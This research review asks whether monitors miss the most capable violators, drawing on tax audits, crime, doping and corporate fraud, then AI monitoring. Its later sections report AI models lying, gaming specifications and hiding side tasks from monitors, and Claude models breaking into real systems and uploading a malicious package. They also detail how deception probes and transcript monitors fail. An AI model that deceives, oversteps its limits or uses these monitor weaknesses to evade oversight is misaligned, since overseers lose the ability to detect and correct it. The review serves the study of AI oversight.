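Less reliable audits would also weaken the case for using features that subjects can fake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that audits let a designer rely on an informative feature that would otherwise be too easy to manipulate. If audits deter only simple fakers, an honest-looking asset statement is still good evidence about most applicants but poor evidence about capable ones.

### Known costs, a published rule and rational subjects

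All of these results are theorems, and each depends on what the designer and the subjects know. The designer in Hu and colleagues' model knows exactly how hard it is for each group to adapt. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that if the designer's estimate of this difficulty is even slightly wrong, there are populations for which a rule that should be perfect does no better than chance. They constructed those populations as worst cases. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, using only rough estimates of what spammers lose by changing their messages, and it still beat a standard classifier.

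Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld suggest choosing the rule that does best in the worst plausible case. If everyone in the earlier example faced the same cost, but the designer knew only that it lay between 2*x* and 4*x*, this approach would set the cut-off at 0.875 and misclassify at most one subject in eight.

Uncertainty about costs probably affects the two groups differently. A designer who estimates costs from caught cases will probably learn mostly about people who find it hard to adapt. In the example, that designer would assume everyone's cost is 4*x* and set the cut-off at 0.75, the most lenient of the undominated rules. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) argue in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* that costs can also change in response to the rule itself. Even a correct estimate may therefore become outdated.

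The second assumption is that the classifier uses a single, published rule. The IRS keeps its scoring formulas secret, which should make them harder to game. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a lasting solution, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. An adviser with hundreds of clients can infer the formulas more easily than a plumber with one return, so secrecy may even widen the difference in capability.

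The designer could also make the rule partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that if the chance of passing rises gradually with the score, subjects may gain too little from a higher score to justify the effort. In the example, the chance of passing could rise steadily from 0 at a score of 0.25 to 1 at a score of 0.75. Raising a score would then take even capable subjects at least as much effort as it was worth, so nobody would adapt. The monitor would still make 250 errors on average, but they would fall equally on both groups, and honest people would put no effort into improving their scores.

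Such a rule is hard to keep to. Once nobody adapts, the designer can see everyone's original score and would do better with a sharp cut-off at 0.5. If subjects expect that switch, they will start adapting again. Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the features instead, since an institution may find it easier to limit the information it receives than to ignore information it already has.

A designer can randomize a classifier without keeping the chosen rule secret. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study a designer who faces a long series of subjects and sees only their adjusted features. The designer does better by drawing a rule at random and revealing it before each subject responds than by drawing it afterwards.

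The third assumption is that subjects respond rationally, and honest people are the least likely to fit it. Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond optimally in practice and expect them to learn a rule gradually, as self-published romance writers did when they traded tips on Amazon's recommendation system in private chat groups. Most honest taxpayers probably never think about how a computer will score their returns.

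If violators adapt and honest subjects don't, part of Hu and colleagues' result fails. At a cut-off of 0.75, the monitor in the example would flag every honest subject with a score between 0.5 and 0.75, in both groups, so being capable would no longer protect them. The only violators to pass would still be capable ones who started at 0.25 or above.

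## Whether skill itself protects violators from detection

Models of strategic classification take a subject's ability to adapt as given, but the tax studies never measured that ability. They used income as a stand-in, and income is also correlated with other things that make evasion hard to detect.

A lack of outside reporting protects careless and careful owners alike. A salaried tax lawyer may know every way to hide income but be unable to hide her wages, because her employer reports them to the IRS. A man who inherited a share of a family partnership may know nothing about tax, yet an ordinary audit will seldom reach the partnership's books. Rich taxpayers can also pay lawyers to contest an examiner's findings, but this protects them only after detection. Capability as defined earlier includes money and advisers, so the income pattern partly reflects capability. The audit data do not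 show how much of the drop at the top comes from capability and how much from a lack of outside reporting.

A cleaner test needs a direct measure of skill and a list of violators compiled independently of the people who catch them. Studies outside tax usually have only one of these. They can show that most violations go undetected, or that the violators who escape are more capable, but a low detection rate doesn't imply that skill protects violators. Police who solved one burglary in ten at random would miss 90% of burglaries and still arrest a representative sample of burglars.

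### Intelligence and arrest

Delinquents and criminals score 8 to 10 points lower on IQ tests than other people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence and Crime*. One proposed explanation, "differential detection", was that the police catch intelligent offenders less often, so studies of known offenders leave them out.

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether delinquents have lower average IQ scores because less intelligent offenders are more likely to be caught. They studied 13-year-olds in the Dunedin Study, which follows a birth cohort in New Zealand, and compared delinquents with a police record to delinquents unknown to the police who reported offences of similar number and seriousness. If detection explained the IQ gap, the delinquents unknown to the police should have scored about as well as non-delinquents. Instead, the two delinquent groups did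 not differ significantly, and both scored below the non-delinquents.

This is the most direct test of the question, and it showed no sign that more intelligent delinquents are better at avoiding a police record. But 13-year-olds have little scope for planning, and a study this size can easily miss a modest effect. Suppose every 10 extra IQ points cut a delinquent's chance of getting a police record by a tenth. Delinquents with records would then average only about 2 points below delinquents as a whole, by the covariance formula given at the start and assuming the usual spread of IQ scores. With 50 children in each group, chance alone would typically move the difference by 3 points.

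Later studies mostly do find an effect. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) found that offenders with higher verbal intelligence more often avoided arrest for their crimes. It used Add Health, a national survey that has followed American adolescents into adulthood. *The relationship between academic achievement and likelihood of police arrest among delinquents* (Yun, Cheong and Walsh, 2013) used the same survey and found that the police were less likely to arrest delinquents who did well at school, even after allowing for self-control and the amount of delinquency. *Evading Detection during Adolescence* (2021), a study of first-time offenders, found that intelligence helped predict re-arrest, while parenting and neighbourhood disorder did not.

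Some other traits that sound useful to a criminal made no difference. People with strong psychopathic traits commit more crimes and report more arrests, but *Psychopathic Personality Traits and the Successful Criminal* (Boccio and Beaver, 2018) found that they are no better at avoiding arrest for the crimes they commit. *The Influence of Low Self-Control and Thoughtfully Reflective Decision Making* (Boccio, Schwartz and Beaver, 2021) linked low self-control to processing by the criminal justice system, but found no such link for reflective decision making. That null result is some evidence against the idea that skill protects offenders, since thinking before acting is close to what skill means here.

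The amount of crime a person commits probably matters more than any of these traits. *Predicting Arrest Probability Across Time* (Coyne) analysed 15 years of data on Americans who were 12 to 16 at the start, and found that self-reported delinquency was the strongest predictor of their pattern of arrests. *Differential Cost Avoidance and Successful Criminal Careers* (Kazemian and Le Blanc, 2007) compared French Canadian offenders' own accounts of their criminal careers with their official records. It found that predicting who would avoid the consequences of crime was particularly hard at early ages, which fits the null result among 13-year-olds. By the offenders' early thirties, the main predictors were drug use, debts and violence, which seem more related to self-control than to intelligence.

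Even the positive results may not reflect skill at hiding. A well-spoken teenager may talk an officer out of an arrest or may live where the police patrol less, and only the first is a capability in the sense used here. The studies also provide little evidence about exceptional ability. In *Criminal Genius*, Oleson (2016) surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 about their offending, and notes that criminologists have done almost no research on gifted adults. In the tax audits, detected evasion drops sharply only inside the top 0.1%, so studies of ordinary offenders could miss a similar drop among the most able.

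### Offenders who earn more per crime

IQ is at best a rough guide to how good someone is at crime. Ouellet and Bouchard (2016), in *Only a matter of time?*, tried to measure criminal skill from its results. They used interviews in which 172 inmates of federal prisons near Montreal reconstructed their crimes, earnings and arrests month by month for up to three years before their imprisonment. They measured skill by the average pay-off per crime, which came to about $245.

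Inmates with a higher average pay-off had a lower risk of arrest in any given month, and an inmate's risk also fell in months when his pay-off rose. Neither low self-control nor a small criminal network made a significant difference once the researchers controlled for the mix of crimes, though both had seemed to raise the risk before that adjustment.

This supports the claim that capable offenders escape more often, with two reservations. Every man in the sample was in prison, so anyone skilled enough to stay out is missing. The inmates also seem to have given one average pay-off for each type of crime. If so, a month counts as more efficient mainly because the offender had moved to better-paid types of crime, which may be harder for the police to detect regardless of the offender's skill. The researchers controlled for the share of drug dealing and other market crimes, but this separates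 types of crime only roughly.

Violators may also have skill that they don't use. McKinley and Ferguson (2021) review research on the precautions that killers take. In one study of 85 serial homicides by 17 offenders, fewer than 20% of the offenders adapted their behaviour to avoid detection, while in another, of 347 child homicides, about half took countermeasures. But all 85 serial homicides had been solved, and the most careful killers may be those the police never identified. Counting precautions may not measure skill well either. *Whiter Than White*, a study of two types of sexual killer, found that one type stayed free longer even though both took most precautions equally often.

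### What athletes admit and what tests find

Researchers can estimate how many athletes dope without catching them by using the randomised-response technique, which lets people answer truthfully without incriminating themselves. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes the original version, proposed by the statistician Warner. Each athlete responds to one of two statements, "I have used doping substances" or "I have never used doping substances", and a hidden roll of a die determines which. The researcher sees only the response, "true" or "not true", and cannot tell which statement it refers to.

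The researcher does know the odds, however. Suppose rolls from 1 to 5 select the first statement and a 6 selects the second. If *π* is the share of athletes who have doped, the share who answer "true" is

*λ* = (5/6) × *π* + (1/6) × (1 − *π*)

If 43.3% answer "true", solving for *π* gives 40%. A common variant replaces the second statement with a harmless question, such as one about birthdays, for which the frequency of yes answers is known.

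Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes in this way at the 2011 World Athletics Championships and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a review of blood doping, gives their estimates alongside the official test results.

| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Doped in the past year (survey estimate) | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Tested positive | 0.5% | 3.6% |

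Part of this gap comes from timing. The survey covered a whole year, but a test shows only what a laboratory can find in one sample, so an athlete who doped in winter and then stopped could admit it in the survey and still pass a test in August.

A meta-analysis cited in *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* found that randomised response gives more valid estimates than direct questions on sensitive subjects, but the estimates can still be too low or too high. Some athletes will deny doping anyway, a problem that *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* warns of in all self-reports, and this lowers the estimate. Careless answers can raise it. In the die example, if a tenth of athletes answered at random, a true rate of 10% would be estimated at 14%.

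*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) re-examines the estimates for both events, and *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) compares the survey method with a rival one. But even if the World Championships estimate were four times too high, doping would still be about 20 times as common as positive tests, so tests would still miss most of it.

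Researchers can't tell whether the dopers who pass are more skilled, because anonymity prevents them from linking an athlete's answer to a test result. By these figures, there was one positive test for every 87 dopers at the World Championships and one for every 16 at the Pan-Arab Games. Athletes at a world championship probably have better doctors and more experience of being tested, so skill could explain the lower rate there, but so could differences in whom the organisers tested and for which drugs.

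### When Arthur Andersen's clients changed auditors

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001, when an accounting scandal at its client Enron, an energy company, destroyed Andersen's reputation. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for whatever Andersen had missed. Journalists had strong reason to look too, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

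Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million, and counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The managers responsible could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it can't have deterred them. If misconduct was equally common in both groups, and the scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, then

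chance of detection in normal times = share exposed among other firms / share exposed among former Andersen clients

The counts below follow from the totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues report.

| | Former Andersen clients | Other firms | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud revealed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
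| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Enforcement by the securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

A new auditor is most likely to find the first two kinds. Pooling them gives Dyck and colleagues' best estimate, a 33% chance of detection (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). "Fraud" is a loose term here, since companies settled the lawsuits without a court ruling on intent.

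On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other firms, which suggests they were not more dishonest to begin with. They had more debt and were more often utilities, but leaving out particular industries hardly changed the results. In 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The assumption that the scrutiny exposed all fraud is surely too strong, but if it missed some, an even smaller share of fraud comes to light in normal times.

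The experiment is good evidence that most corporate fraud goes undetected, but it compares how often fraud surfaced and does not measure how well anyone had hidden it.

The study's closest measure of capability is company size, since large companies can afford better accountants and lawyers. Contrary to the expected pattern, the chance of detection for securities fraud was 47% among large companies and 29% among smaller ones. Dyck and colleagues explain that lawyers reliably sue large companies because they have the money to pay, and may not bother with small ones. On the two other measures available for both groups, smaller companies had a slightly higher chance of detection.

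### When capable violators take on more

Capable violators may also attempt larger violations, which monitors are more likely to flag. Suppose skill halves the chance that an examiner recognises a violation, from 0.8 to 0.4, but skilled violators take so much more that the monitor flags 30% of them, compared with 10% of unskilled violators. Skilled violators then have a 0.12 chance of being caught, compared with 0.08 for unskilled violators, so they will be overrepresented among those caught.

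Among the Montreal inmates, higher pay-offs went with fewer arrests, so larger crimes did not bring more risk. An offender who earns more per crime can also commit fewer crimes for the same income, but one who trusts his skill may commit more. Ouellet and Bouchard calculate from earlier research that the least active assault offenders had 0.35 to 0.66 arrests a year, while the most active had 3.5 or more despite a lower risk per assault. They also cite a study of young offenders in which those who thought they were less likely than others to be arrested were arrested more.

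Outside tax, there is much better evidence that monitors miss most violations than that they miss the most capable violators. On balance, the arrest studies suggest that intelligent or high-earning offenders have some advantage, but the effect is uncertain and hard to separate from background and type of crime. The strongest evidence against such an advantage would be a full list of adult violators, with skill measured separately, showing that the more skilled were at least as likely to be detected. Moffitt and Silva found that the chance of detection was roughly the same across skill levels, but only among children. The advantage may be clearer in tax because rich evaders can pay specialists to conceal their evasion, while most offenders have to rely on their own ability.

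## Where AI misbehaviour monitors get their examples

Unlike a tax authority, a company that monitors an AI model can keep a full record of what the model wrote and did. However, it is harder to label which records show misbehaviour. A tax examiner can compare a return with bank statements, but whether a model lied or cheated often depends on what it knew or was trying to do, which no document can confirm. Researchers therefore build and test monitors mostly on misbehaviour they arranged themselves.

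### How the monitors work

The simplest monitor is a language model instructed to look for misbehaviour in another model's actions or written reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one in which the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model reads transcripts after the event and a second filter checks what it flags. This kind of monitor can run without labelled examples because it relies on what the language model has already learned about misbehaviour. Its builders still need examples to choose the instructions and the alarm threshold, and to measure how often it is wrong.

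Developers train a classifier on thousands of transcripts labelled as misbehaviour or benign, adjusting it until its classifications match the labels.

A probe works on the watched model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in a reply, the probe calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

and flags the reply when the score passes a threshold. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, give an example of the usual training data. The same sentence, that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, appears once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The sentence is true both times, so the "deceptive" example doesn't contain a falsehood.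 The probe learns whatever differs inside the model between the two instructions, which may or may not be what happens when it lies.

### Where the labels come from

Many examples labelled as misbehaviour come from models that were told to misbehave. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, includes many such cases. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right.

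Researchers also train models to misbehave. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made 13 such models at the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour, collected a model's replies under those instructions, had a second model tidy the replies, and trained the first model on them with the instructions removed. One of the models assumes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender if asked.

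Other examples are synthetic, such as programs that a language model wrote in both secure and insecure versions. Only a few examples come from real incidents, and only from those that someone noticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its safeguards using what it learned from disrupting malicious uses of Claude. Those cases involve human misuse, but a model's own misbehaviour must also be noticed before anyone can learn from it.

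| | Tax audits | AI monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Source of most research labels | Returns drawn by lot | Scenarios that researchers wrote |
| Cases picked on suspicion | Operational audits | Transcripts that a monitor flagged |
| Who decides the label | An examiner with financial records | The scenario's design, a reviewer or another language model |
| Typical error | Hidden income recorded as honest | A staged case that isn't real misbehaviour, or hidden misbehaviour recorded as benign |
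| Random sample of real behaviour | Yes, though examiners miss some evasion | None with reliable labels |

A developer could randomly sample a million real transcripts far more cheaply than the IRS can audit a thousand taxpayers. Random sampling would remove the problem of selective labels, but reviewers could still miss misbehaviour, as IRS examiners miss violations in random audits.

Staged examples avoid examination failure because researchers know in advance which ones contain misbehaviour. However, they cover only the misbehaviour that researchers thought of and managed to produce. An IRS selection model trained on false returns that the agency's own examiners had filled in would have the same limitation.

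### Twenty-two monitors on staged misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, divided into three groups. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one contains misbehaviour.

Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code. The researchers created sycophancy and bias cases by taking questions with known answers and adding a misleading hint, such as a user saying they are certain the answer is D. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it.

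Specification gaming means doing well on the measure of success without doing the task. To produce it, Yang and colleagues planted loopholes, for example by mentioning that an automated reviewer reads the author's notes and that the notes can influence its score. Two people then had to agree that the response exploited the loophole. Unclear cases were left out because, they explain, it is often impossible to tell gaming from incompetence in natural failures. Even the hardest group therefore contains only misbehaviour that two people could recognise.

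The 22 monitors were fairly cheap models, and several are now well behind the best available. Their miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Yang and colleagues varied the instructions for some monitors, asking them to quote evidence or showing them a few labelled examples first. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

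| Monitor | Plain question | Must quote evidence | Sees labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32% | 25%, 50% | 18%, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 13%, 53% | 22%, 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15%, 36% | 7%, 58% | 11%, 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 20%, 36% | 30%, 29% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that better instructions mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. This was true of the first three monitors, but Qwen3-14B improved on both measures when it had to quote evidence.

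Half of the benchmark's responses contain misbehaviour, and in real use the share would be far smaller. If 1,000 transcripts in a million contained misbehaviour, Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the plain question, would flag 850 of them along with about 360,000 benign ones, so reviewers would find one violation in every 424 flagged transcripts. Ordinary transcripts would probably cause fewer false alarms, because many of the benchmark's benign responses come from scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour.

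### Training on the easy cases

Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor on up to 153,581 examples of benign behaviour and easily constructed misbehaviour. Its position is similar to that of an agency that learns from simple violators but has to catch other kinds.

Training the monitor on insecure code cut its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but raised its miss rate for specification gaming in programming tasks from 49% to 86%. Training on the whole collection did not prepare the monitor for specification gaming either, and it still missed 70% of cases. Training on sycophancy in question answering gave the monitor low miss rates almost everywhere, but only because it flagged 64% to 93% of benign responses.

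Results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, suggest that training on insecure code raised miss rates by making the monitor flag less often, not by reducing its skill. The model was already poor at recognising specification gaming before training, when it flagged 57% of gamed programming tasks and 47% of honest ones. After training it flagged 10% and 1%, so the gap barely changed, from 10 percentage points to 9. Training had taught it not to flag anything that didn't resemble insecure code.

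A developer who checked this monitor only on insecure code would think it nearly perfect. However, the experiment compares kinds of misbehaviour rather than violators of different capability, so it only indirectly supports the worry that monitors miss capable violators.

### Whether a staged lie is a lie

Developers worry most about strategic deception, in which a model deceives people to achieve something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), argues that researchers don't have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. The paper gives several reasons why staged lies may not be strategic deception.

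A model may deceive by reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead without thinking about what predators believe. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to change an opponent's mind. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

A model may also be role-playing during a test. One test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to answer the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. When researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

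Or the prompt may change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity so firmly that Smith and colleagues think its false statements about itself may have been honest.

Sometimes a model simply follows awkward instructions. A user who claimed to be making a biological weapon asked Gemma, a Google model, a multiple-choice question and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then described this as a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. That disclosure makes it very unlikely that the answer was meant to deceive the user.

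Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by labelling a reply as deceptive only if the model's written reasoning includes an explicit intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of 2025, but it labels a deceptive reply as benign if the model doesn't write that intention down. They claim only that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones.

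Cooney and colleagues found a similar problem in seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie. They saw little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. One model, trained to think its user was female, assumed the user was male in 23% of tests.

For their own 13 models, Cooney and colleagues discarded replies in which the written reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the lies that would be hardest to detect. They acknowledge that the problem is circular, because to prove that a model is lying, researchers must first find out what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test cases can therefore include only lies that someone can expose in at least one setting.

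### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on models prompted to lie and on models they had trained to lie. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5. A standard deception probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A new probe, which reads the model's activations when it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

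A language model that read the liars' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

The failures had more than one cause. The standard probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also did badly when the researchers only prompted a model to keep the user's gender secret, so training alone doesn't explain their failures. The new probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the model had made its lies harder to detect. The probes still ranked lies above honest replies more often than chance, so the choice of threshold also contributed to the failures.

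von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what probes learn instead of honesty. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and collected 8,916 true and false answers. They also wrote questions in which the wrong answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model might answer "(13)" or "[11]".

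The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the probe always ranks true answers as more truthful than false ones, 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means it almost always ranks the false ones higher.

| What the probe was trained on | True answer from the normal assistant, false one from the character | Both answers placed after the character's instructions | Wrong answer obeys the format |
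|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the instructions demand a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the first column, a probe can succeed by detecting which instructions the model received. In the second, that clue is absent, and two of the earlier probes drop below chance. The last column suggests that the earlier probes had partly learned to detect obedience, probably because the honest replies in their training data were also the obedient ones.

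Von Klinski and colleagues built the fourth probe themselves and chose its training data to break the link between truth and obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its 0.98 on the characters' answers is better evidence that more varied examples help. But they expect other misleading clues to remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed their tests for three such clues almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

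*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a similar gap on Liars' Bench. In one part of the benchmark, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. Of the three probes the benchmark's creators tried, only the one trained on Liars' Bench detected these lies.

### Untruths that nobody staged

The most encouraging results come from falsehoods that researchers did not arrange. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as those about the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently contain the facts. Casademunt and colleagues prompted two Qwen models to judge their own answers as if another model had written them. The judgements were nearly as accurate as those of GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship. Probes trained on general facts were about as accurate for one model and somewhat less accurate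 for the other.

This is good evidence that detectors can transfer to lies that arise in ordinary commercial training. But the test was easier than the one developers face. Casademunt and colleagues chose the probe's settings partly by trying them on a few censored questions, and they excluded answers that were hard to classify as true or false. They could also check the answers against well-known facts, as the IRS can check a salary against an employer's report, but there is no such record of a model's intentions.

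### Four intrusions in plain sight

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

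The record of incidents depends heavily on how transcripts are searched. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three in July, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some runs that had also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation investigating the incidents, and one contained a fourth intrusion, from January.

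Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case, which came from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing.

Anthropic also changed how it labelled the incidents. In July, it treated them mainly as operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had judged the behaviour misaligned. Investigators had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real.

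A monitor can miss a violation even when the model doesn't try to hide it. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, but the company's monitor for reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident anyway. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, and about 50% once investigators removed the written reasoning, in which the model kept asserting that everything was simulated.

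Other safeguards did better, though one result overstates their performance. Classifiers that block cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but they reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise, so they would also have stopped a run in which the model behaved honestly.

Anthropic has since built simulations based on the incidents, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, its reasoning treated the systems or the people as fake, this time correctly. The simulations therefore cannot measure how often it would take such actions when it believed the harm was real.

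We would expect to find four open intrusions if models never conceal misbehaviour, but also if they often conceal it and searches rarely detect the concealed cases. Suppose half of all serious incidents involve concealment, and a search detects 90% of the open ones but 2% of the concealed ones. Concealed incidents would then make up about 2% of those found, and four finds in a row would all be open 92% of the time. If the search detected 45% of concealed incidents, all four would be open only 20% of the time, and finding four open ones would be fairly strong evidence against that much concealment.

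Complete transcripts make it hard for a model to hide an action altogether, which is a reason to think the recognition rate is well above 2%. But the large search looked for internet access, so it could miss a model that quietly sabotaged a task without going online. The models also had little reason to hide anything, because the exercises instructed them to break into a system. All four incidents took place in environments built by the same outside company.

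## Whether more capable models are harder to monitor

The Claude models that broke into real systems did not try to hide it, so we can learn little from those incidents about how detection changes as models get better at hiding. To find out, researchers have to vary the capabilities of the watched model and the monitor separately. Developers use new models as monitors as well as agents, so a more capable agent often faces a more capable monitor, and whether monitoring gets harder depends on which of them improves more.

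A model can also be hard to monitor without hiding anything, for instance because it writes down fewer steps or steps that a reader can't follow. Experiments on such models don't show how well a monitor would work on a model that was trying to avoid detection.

### Agents told to hide a second task

For *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR gave each agent an ordinary task and a secret side task, and told it not to alert a monitor. The monitor read the transcript without the secret instructions and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something besides the ordinary task. METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger an alarm. It measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes about half the time.

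Monitors caught agents more often when the monitor had a longer time horizon, and less often when the agent did. When the monitors couldn't see the agents' written reasoning, the ratio of the two time horizons predicted how often an agent finished the side task without being flagged.

Monitors caught more violations when they could read the model's reasoning. Averaged across monitors, the catch rate for GPT-5 was 52% with its reasoning hidden and 80% with it visible. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was smaller, from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. METR first reported a gain for GPT-5 of more than 50 percentage points, then corrected it to about 28 in July 2026.

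These agents were trying to conceal something, but most did it badly. METR had not trained them to hide, and they often discussed the side task openly or repeated obviously suspicious actions. There were only six main tasks and nine side tasks. Part of the weakest monitors' disadvantage came from limits on how much text they could process. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached its length limit on 23% of runs, and METR counted those as unsuspicious. A run counted as uncaught only if the agent finished the side task, so a stronger agent could score higher just by finishing more side tasks.

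### Four games between a monitor and an evader

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to stop it. They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the evader's rating is *H* and the monitor's is *G*, the monitor wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

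They then compared these ratings with the models' general capability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

| Game | Evader's goal | Evader's rating as capability rises | Monitor's rating as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its role from five other players | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of its assigned answer | Flat | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Plant a hidden fault in a program | Rises steeply | Rises slightly |
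| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Mostly flat | Rises |

In three of the four games, capability helped the monitor more than the evader. The exception was the game closest to real sabotage, where stronger models were more likely to produce a fault that worked. Monitors were no more likely to miss these working faults than those produced by weaker models. The same effect may partly explain METR's results.

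The straight-line part of this model separates the three quantities. Let *x* be the monitor's general capability and *d* the watched model's lead. If a point of general capability adds *m*ₕ points to the evader's rating and *m*₉ to the monitor's, then

*H* − *G* = constant + *m*ₕ × *d* + (*m*ₕ − *m*₉) × *x*

A bigger lead lowers the monitor's chances whenever *m*ₕ is above zero. If both models improve equally, *d* stays the same, and the monitor's chances rise when *m*₉ is larger than *m*ₕ and fall when it is smaller.

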